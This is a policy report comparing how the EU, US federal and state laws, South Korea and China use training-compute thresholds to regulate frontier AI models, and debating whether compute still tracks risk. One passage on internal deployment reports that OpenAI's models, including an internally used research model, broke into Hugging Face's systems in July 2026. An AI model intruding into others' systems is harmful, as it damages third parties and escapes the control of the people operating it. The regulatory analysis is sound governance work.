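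The result in the second row depends on whether the firm knows or can estimate how much compute the original developer used. If it does neither, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The firm's 5 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed that limit, so it could become a provider because the original developer did not disclose its compute.

In the third row, the firm must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties for the modified model. Its documentation, copyright policy and content summary need to cover only the modification.

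The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the threshold. If a firm adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model that took 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the firm has added less than a third of the original compute, so the criterion does not make it a provider, and the original developer's version is still below 10^25. The criterion is only indicative, however, and the Commission could treat the firm as a provider if the change were significant.

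### No cap, no licence and little about energy

None of these provisions limits the size of a training run. A developer can train a model with 10^27 FLOP if it meets its duties, and the Act requires no licence to buy chips, build a data centre or start training. The requirement to secure a model's physical infrastructure comes closest to regulating data centres, but it protects the model and does not limit a company's computing capacity. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a model's risks or withdraw it from the market. Such an order would address a problem with that model, and the provider could continue its other training runs.

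Under Annex XI of the Act, a model's technical file must include its known or estimated energy consumption and the compute used in training. Providers give this file to the AI Office only on request. The office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has since published answers to common questions, including some on energy documentation. Chapter V sets no limit on energy use, and separate EU rules cover the energy performance of data centres.

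### Models used only inside the developer

A developer may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, revised May 2026), a legal commentary, points out that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. One important internal use is helping to design and train the next model. It is unsettled whether the Act covers a model that is used internally but has not been released.

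Developers have a good argument that the Act does not cover general-purpose models they use only internally. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that put AI systems "into service", which includes their own use, but it covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 adds that the model duties should not apply to models used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, concludes that internal use is generally out of scope unless one of those two conditions is not met.

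Internal models could fail to meet these conditions quite often. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that sells AI might struggle to argue that a model isn't essential if it writes much of the product's code. Pistillo finds a stronger argument in another sentence of Recital 97, which treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Internal models usually need such a system to be useful, for example one that lets them run code and search company files. On this reading, almost any serious internal deployment in the EU could bring the model within the Act, though one would still have to explain why the recital makes an exception for internal processes.

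In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI found that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role, which made it more pressing to know whether the Act covers such models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because they keep it in-house. The Act's wording supports that warning, but it does not show that a model used only by staff in California is on the "Union market". Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

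There is less uncertainty if a company eventually releases the model in the EU. The Commission expects notification as soon as the company can foresee crossing the threshold. It also interprets the model's lifecycle broadly, so the risk assessment includes the period of internal use.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

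The Commission has limited capacity to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had a staff of 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). According to CADE, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions prove insufficient. By October 2026, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

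The staff may have many models to cover. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and it could not rule out another 22. The list ends in mid-2025, so the present number is almost certainly higher. The compute figures are estimates, and Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision. For many of the others, it inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in Epoch AI's test on models with known totals. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, estimated at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, could therefore be below the threshold. The Commission is in a better position because it can ask developers for their own figures.

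Governments have been pressing for a change since at least 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10^25.

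Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would only temporarily reduce the number of models covered. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The central projection for 2027 is close to the number of models that Epoch AI had found above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, so the Commission would soon have to consider raising the threshold again.

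## Model size in the laws of the United States, South Korea and China

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 introduced a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, ten times the EU's figure. California and New York later put the same threshold into statutes, and South Korea chose it for the decree under its AI Basic Act. Crossing the threshold triggers duties to report, publish or plan, but developers that meet those duties can train models of any size. China regulates AI services closely, but its binding rules contain no such threshold.

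### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform tasks posing a serious risk to security. Developers can't apply that definition before training because they don't yet know what the model will be able to do. The order therefore set a provisional technical test of more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations used in training, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Including integer operations prevented developers from avoiding the test by doing part of the training in whole numbers, which some chips can do.

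Companies with models above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of their safety tests. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. A company could still release a model after reporting an alarming test result. The department proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the proposal became final.

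California's SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties at the same threshold. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, and fine-tuned versions of them if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. (CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives the fine-tuning figure as 10^25.) Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Fines for the most serious violations could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first offence and 30% for later ones.

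Falling computing prices would have raised SB 1047's effective compute threshold without any decision by a regulator, because the bill's main test required a model to use more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. If an Nvidia H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 50% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours and costs $112 million, so the two thresholds nearly coincide. At $1 an hour, the same run would cost $56 million and the bill would not cover it.

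Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence when smaller, specialised ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". CSIS also describes strong opposition from industry, especially to the shutdown requirement, which none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains. The state laws that followed also dropped the duties SB 1047 would have put on operators of computing clusters.

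### What California kept

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also by state senator Scott Wiener. It has applied since 1 January 2026, though CSIS gives a date one year later. The Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It keeps this threshold from the vetoed bill but drops the cost test.

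Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is a company that has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power on a model. The European Commission's one-third rule can make a firm that adapts another company's model a provider. SB 53 counts only the firm's own compute, so a firm that adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has no obligations under it, even if the original model took 3 × 10^26.

SB 53 then adds a revenue test. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The two groups have different duties:

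- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- A large frontier developer must also publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and review it every year. It must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

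The California statute's definition of catastrophic risk, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The statute also imposes a duty on internal use, which is still an open question under the EU's Act, but the state receives only summaries and cannot approve or refuse the use.

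The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, owe the state incident reports and face no fine under this provision for failing to send them. An earlier version of the bill would have had the attorney general propose ways to deal with dangerous smaller developers, though the legislature would have had to pass another law before the Act covered them. The final text left this provision out. The Act does require California's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

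Outsiders can't easily tell which companies SB 53 covers. CSIS found only three models above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's list as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It concluded that the Act would in practice reach those two developers. But Anthropic had already published a compliance framework under SB 53 in December 2025, although none of its models was among the three. Developers know how much compute they have used but often don't disclose it, so a public list is probably a poor guide to which of them exceed the threshold.

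### New York and the other states

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that passed the legislature in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, along with cheaper models distilled from them at a cost of at least $5 million. CSIS thinks the distillation clause was a response to DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model with a reported training cost of about $6 million. It also points out that a developer could get around such a clause by using another technique to reach the same result.

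Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended Act uses California's tests of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and it no longer mentions distillation. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. California usually allows 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill. The Act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

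AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that Illinois has enacted SB 315, which requires frontier developers to use outside evaluators. California and New York considered the same requirement but removed it. California only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Massachusetts's S. 2630 would copy California's threshold, revenue test and optional audits. It was still under discussion in mid-2026, as was Michigan's H.B. 4668, which CSIS described as not close to final approval.

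Unlike the others, Michigan's bill sets its thresholds in dollars rather than operations. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had also spent more than $100 million on compute for its models in the past year. At $2 per H100-hour, $5 million pays for about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. The annual total includes earlier experiments, which a FLOP count for one model leaves out even though a cheap final run can depend on hundreds of them.

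The Trump administration tried to stop the states from passing any AI laws. Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and an executive order that December created a task force to challenge those laws in court. The administration's policy on frontier models changed only after Anthropic announced a model that was unusually capable at hacking.

### A classified test instead of a FLOP count

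Anthropic gave a restricted group access to that model, Mythos, in April 2026. It could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered having the government review models before release, and Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a possible order under which models would be released only "after they've been proven safe".

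The result, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, was milder. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires several departments to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' ability in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model", and training compute is not part of the definition.

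Developers can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and they can help choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for developing or releasing a model.

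This test addresses Newsom's objection to SB 1047 because it can identify a small model that is very good at breaking into computers. Unlike a FLOP count, it can't be applied before a model exists, and its threshold is classified, so a developer depends on the government to learn whether it is covered. The test also considers only cyber skills, so it would leave out a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had only modest hacking skills.

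The scheme soon became less voluntary in practice. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, according to CSIS. In September the administration issued another order and reached an accord with the industry. By mid-October it had not published its framework, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI …* that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with other governments.

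"De facto licensing" is a fair description if developers feel unable to release a model until officials are satisfied, and the June directive gave them good reason to feel that way. But a statutory licence comes with published criteria, a deadline and usually a right of appeal, whereas a company that waits for informal approval may have no decision to challenge in court. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force more recently told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

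### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would write federal supervision into law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Like SB 53, the July text, from Trahan's office (2026), defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it.

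The FRONTIER Act's test for companies differs from California's. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a "large frontier developer" is one that, over the previous 36 months, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A start-up that took in $60 million and spent $2 billion would be large under this test but not under SB 53, so the act would close much of the gap that California left. A Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds by regulation and would have to review them at least every two years.

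Each very large developer would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to check continuously whether it was keeping catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Lori Trahan's office, and the reporting duties also cover models in internal use. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

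The most disputed point in an earlier draft by the same two representatives, the Great American AI Act, was its effect on state law. According to the forum post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, the draft used roughly California's thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue, and would have required audits twice a year. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws specifically about the development of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that the sweeping bar on state laws made it harmful overall.

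Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing advanced models and independent organisations do the verification. Hashim and colleagues regard this as effectively a formal version of what the administration already does. Because the requirement applies only at release, a company could complete a very large training run without approval.

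The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in a model's life, with government evaluators working inside AI companies and testing models before internal as well as external deployment. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and a discussion draft in early December. Because Maloy is a Republican, it is the only one of the three with support from both parties. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The bill would also include civil penalties and serve as a floor for state law, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office.

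One clause of the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input and the easiest to measure. CAISI could presumably use this power to limit the size of a training run or the amount of computing a company devotes to experiments. The law would then limit compute itself, rather than only using it as a trigger.

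The draft itself sets no cap, and a regulator might never use the power or might apply it to something else, such as the number of AI agents doing research. CAISI could also require specific levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If training compute at the frontier kept growing about fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, it would increase roughly elevenfold in that time.

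### A compute limit in a California bill

On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would limit compute directly. It would cap the share of its computing power that a company could use for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill applies to developers that spent more than $1 billion on such work in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project.

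Because the cap is a percentage, it would not set a maximum size for training runs. If the limit were 50%, a company that doubled its data centres could double the compute it spent on research. It could also stay within the limit by serving more customers. The bill would add a delay after each change to a model's parameters. During the delay, a very large developer could sell access to the model or use it for safety work, but could not use it to automate its own research. The cap and the delay would both begin on 1 April 2027.

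Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reads the bill as also allowing speed limits and even absolute limits on capabilities, which the government could change over time. He endorses the bill, though he says that a year ago he would have worried about officials implementing such a law badly. Another bill from the same day, SB 11, would impose a moratorium. A federal law could still override all of these bills. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the draft Great American AI Act, if adopted as written, could conflict with some of California's proposals.

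### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it regulates how AI is used. It gives extra duties to operators of "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, and it requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. Article 32, by contrast, applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a level that the government sets by presidential decree.

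The decree sets that level at 10^26 FLOP. A system must also use the most advanced AI technology and pose risks that could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the European Commission, the ministry cannot designate a capable model below that level under this article.

An operator of a system that meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's lifecycle, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These duties resemble those in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, but the compute threshold is ten times higher. When the law took effect, officials said that no model in the world yet met all three conditions. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is five times the compute threshold, so either the ministry did not accept such estimates or Grok 4 did not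 meet at least one of the other two conditions.

The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a domestic representative, with size judged by revenue and user numbers, not compute. If a company fails to meet its Article 32 duties, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys that order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government promised to hold off on fines for at least the first year.

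### China, Japan and the United Kingdom

Chinese rules apply mainly when a company offers an AI service to the public. The central text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, has been in force since August 2023. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China and expressly excludes research and use inside an organisation when the public has no access.

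A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. An accompanying technical standard describes how to check training data and test answers for prohibited content. It also tells providers that build on someone else's foundation model to use one that has been filed with the authorities. Since September 2025, separate rules have required visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in its metadata.

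None of these duties depends on training compute. A small company with a modest public chatbot may have to file it, while a laboratory that trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and used it only for its own research would not have to file it under the Interim Measures. Other laws, such as those on data security, would still apply to the laboratory. The Measures do mention computing power, but to encourage sharing it and using it more efficiently, much like the international texts that treat compute as a resource.

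Some non-binding Chinese documents refer to scale. In 2024, a group of legal scholars published a draft AI law with a category of "critical" AI that would have included foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use. The draft left the level for others to set and never became a government bill. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a standards body issued in September 2025 under the guidance of the internet regulator, grades risks by a system's setting, its level of intelligence and its scale, meaning how widely people use it. A December 2025 draft regulation on AI companions also measured scale by use, and would have required a security assessment once a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

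This emphasis suits a system mainly concerned with what the public sees. It also avoids a conflict with industrial policy. The Chinese government wants its developers to train larger models despite American chip controls, and a compute threshold would burden them just as they caught up.

Japan has no compute threshold. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful cases and give guidance, but it sets no fines and does not define a category of large models. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, and existing regulators apply their own rules in their sectors. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but the government has not introduced a bill. A law based on that phrase would eventually need some kind of threshold to determine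 which companies it covers.

The table sets the main laws beside a selection of the proposals and the revoked order.

| Jurisdiction and text | What it measures | Number | Main duty | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, AI Act | Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents | In force |
| US, Executive Order 14110 | Training compute | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological models) | Report training plans and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
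| US, Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability | Classified | None; developers may offer early access | In force |
| US, FRONTIER Act (July text) | Training compute, revenue and AI spending | 10^26 operations; $50 million and $1 billion for large developers | Report; the largest also need outside verification | Bill, since revised |
| California, SB 1047 | Training compute and its cost | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
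| California, SB 53 | Training compute and revenue | 10^26 operations; $500 million for large developers | Publish safety information, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| California, SB 27 | Training compute and research spending | 10^25 FLOP and $1 billion | Limit the share of compute used for AI research | Bill, December 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Training compute and revenue | 10^26 operations; $500 million for large developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Takes effect January 2027 |
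| Michigan, H.B. 4668 | Cost of compute | $5 million per model and $100 million a year | Safety protocol, outside audits | Bill |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Training compute, technology and risk | 10^26 FLOP | Manage risks and report to the ministry | In force since January 2026 |
| China, Interim Measures | Public access to a service | None | Security assessment and filing for some services | In force since August 2023 |
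| Japan, AI Promotion Act | No test of scale | None | Cooperate with government policy | In force since 2025 |
| United Kingdom | No general AI statute | None | Rules of existing regulators | No bill introduced |

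## Whether training compute still tracks capability and risk

The compute thresholds in these laws depend on the assumption that a model trained with more FLOP will usually be more capable and therefore more dangerous. That was reasonable when lawmakers chose the thresholds in 2023 and 2024, but it has weakened because developers now get much of their progress from better algorithms and reinforcement learning. Governments can still use FLOP counts to decide which developers to watch, but the counts have become a poor guide to what a particular model can do.

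### The case for a FLOP count

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler published a detailed defence of compute thresholds in August 2024. They admit that training compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk". But they argue that a law has to pick out the few models that deserve scrutiny, and that every closer measure of risk is harder to get or arrives too late.

A developer can estimate its training compute in advance, so a regulator can ask for strong security during training, when a thief could already copy the model. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. Compute is also harder to game than a benchmark score. A developer could arrange a low score on a particular benchmark without giving up much, but if it cuts compute to stay below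 a threshold while using the same algorithms, it ends up with a worse model.

Governments have made little use of cloud providers' ability to check training compute figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European and American rules relied on developers' self-reported figures.

Training compute affects risk indirectly. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and models with lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks. More capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them, and more people come to rely on them. Heim and Koessler accept that these relationships are all inexact. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. The harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

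They would therefore use a threshold only as an "initial filter". A developer whose model crossed it would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needs. Other laws use thresholds this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, although a platform of that size could be harmless.

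Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) makes the opposing case. *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari's survey of the debate, summarizes her position as being that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore improvements to a model's answers after training. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper lacked nuance about the role of thresholds. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats a threshold as a final judgment of a model's risk, but it doesn't answer Hooker's factual claim, because even a threshold used only as a first filter fails if the correlation between compute and risk becomes weak enough.

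### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. Suppose that efficiency triples each year, so that a given capability takes a third as much compute as it did the year before. In three years, the compute needed to match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP would be:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The thresholds in California, New York and South Korea would stop covering such a model almost immediately, and the EU's would stop after about 25 months. At the end of the three years, the EU would still class it as a general-purpose model, but its provider would have no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk.

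Training costs would no longer protect small firms from the rules and would instead undermine the rules' purpose. At the prices Heim and Koessler use, the later run would cost about $2.6 million. They also cite a finding that the computation available per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, the run would cost a little under $1 million, which many more organisations could afford.

A tripling each year is close to what researchers have measured. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. The range matters a good deal for the law:

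| Required compute halves every | Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after three years | Above the EU threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^24 | No |
| 7.6 months (the example above) | 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | No |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^23 | No |

Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so their estimate leaves out most of what developers gain after pre-training. With those gains included, the rate for practical capability is probably higher.

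How much this matters depends again on the law's purpose. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest training run in three years will use about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 17,000 times as much as the model in the example. A law meant for the most advanced models can leave that smaller model out, but a law meant to catch every model that could help an amateur make a pathogen has to cover it.

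Heim and Koessler answer that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, because defenders' tools improve too. Most company networks might be vulnerable to a model this year but patched against it within three years. Under the tripling assumption, a capability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP takes about two years to become available below 10^25. The first developer to reach it has to test its model and report the results, so governments have that long to prepare for models that match it with less compute. This is a good argument for covering the largest models, but only if someone acts on the reports.

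The same trend can make a newer model stronger than an older one that took more compute. On the scale that Epoch AI uses to combine benchmarks, the frontier has advanced by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its successor, GPT-5. CSIS found three models above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's list, including GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. The list is incomplete, so GPT-5 may also have passed the threshold, but if the list is right, California's definition of a frontier model covers GPT-4.5 and not the stronger GPT-5.

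### More models above the threshold

Growth in training compute causes the opposite problem: a fixed threshold catches more models every year, including many no longer near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more models added each year than the year before. Epoch AI's projections for 10^26 are broadly consistent with these forecasts.

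Heim and Koessler wrote that a threshold could be set above, at or below the frontier. In August 2024 they placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so the EU's threshold was at the frontier and the American one above it. Grok 4 has since raised the frontier above both. The EU's threshold is now a fiftieth of the largest known training run, which by their classification would be "a very cautious approach", although EU regulators did not choose to be that cautious.

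The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold. Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The Commission has the power to do this, but the same growth in training compute would soon push many models past the new threshold too.

Heim and Koessler also mention a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP today. This would keep the number of covered models steadier, but a developer could no longer tell from its own records whether the law applied to it. It would need to know the size of the largest run, which a rival may keep secret. One very large run could also release every other company from its duties at once, even though their models were no safer. A regulator could avoid some of these problems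 by publishing the figure once a year and giving notice before it took effect.

Heim and Koessler describe a possible "regulatory dilemma" in which a regulator has reason to raise a threshold because it covers too many models, but also to lower it because algorithms have improved. More staff would ease the dilemma, since the number of covered models is a problem mainly when the regulator can't read all their reports.

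### Reinforcement learning

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Counting it would also require developers to recalculate after every small change. They acknowledged estimates that changes after pre-training could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but they did not expect such changes to let a model overtake others that had used orders of magnitude more compute in pre-training.

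Figures from late 2026 allow a rough test of that expectation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, compared models' loss after pre-training with their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, gives these values for four OpenAI models:

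| Model | Loss after pre-training | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 were about equally good at predicting text when pre-training ended, so the 15.5-point gap came later, mostly from reinforcement learning that taught o1 to reason at length before it answers. GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training of the four and still scored 12 points below o3. OpenAI has not disclosed the difference in compute between those two models, so the comparison doesn't strictly refute Heim and Koessler, but it suggests that post-training can outweigh a substantial advantage in pre-training.

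The effect is smaller among three models from one company. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The statutes avoid part of this problem because, contrary to the advice, they count more than pre-training. California includes reinforcement learning in its total, and the Commission's guidelines include most training that improves a model. But even a complete count can understate how much reinforcement learning improves a model. The 70-billion-parameter model from the first section took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train. Reinforcement learning on a trillion tokens, at about ten operations per parameter per token, would add 7 × 10^23 FLOP. That would raise the model's legal total by only 11%, even if the training improved the model as much as o1's did.

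### Inference

A trained model can also do better by using more compute on each question, either to reason for longer or to make many attempts and choose the best. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this might make a model below a training-compute threshold as powerful as models above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach".

Ord thinks a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, because the gains level off until researchers find ways past each plateau. But he also reproduces ARC Prize results in which performance on a reasoning test for AI kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase. Ansari gives a hypothetical example, not a measurement, in which a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass needs only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples repeatedly.

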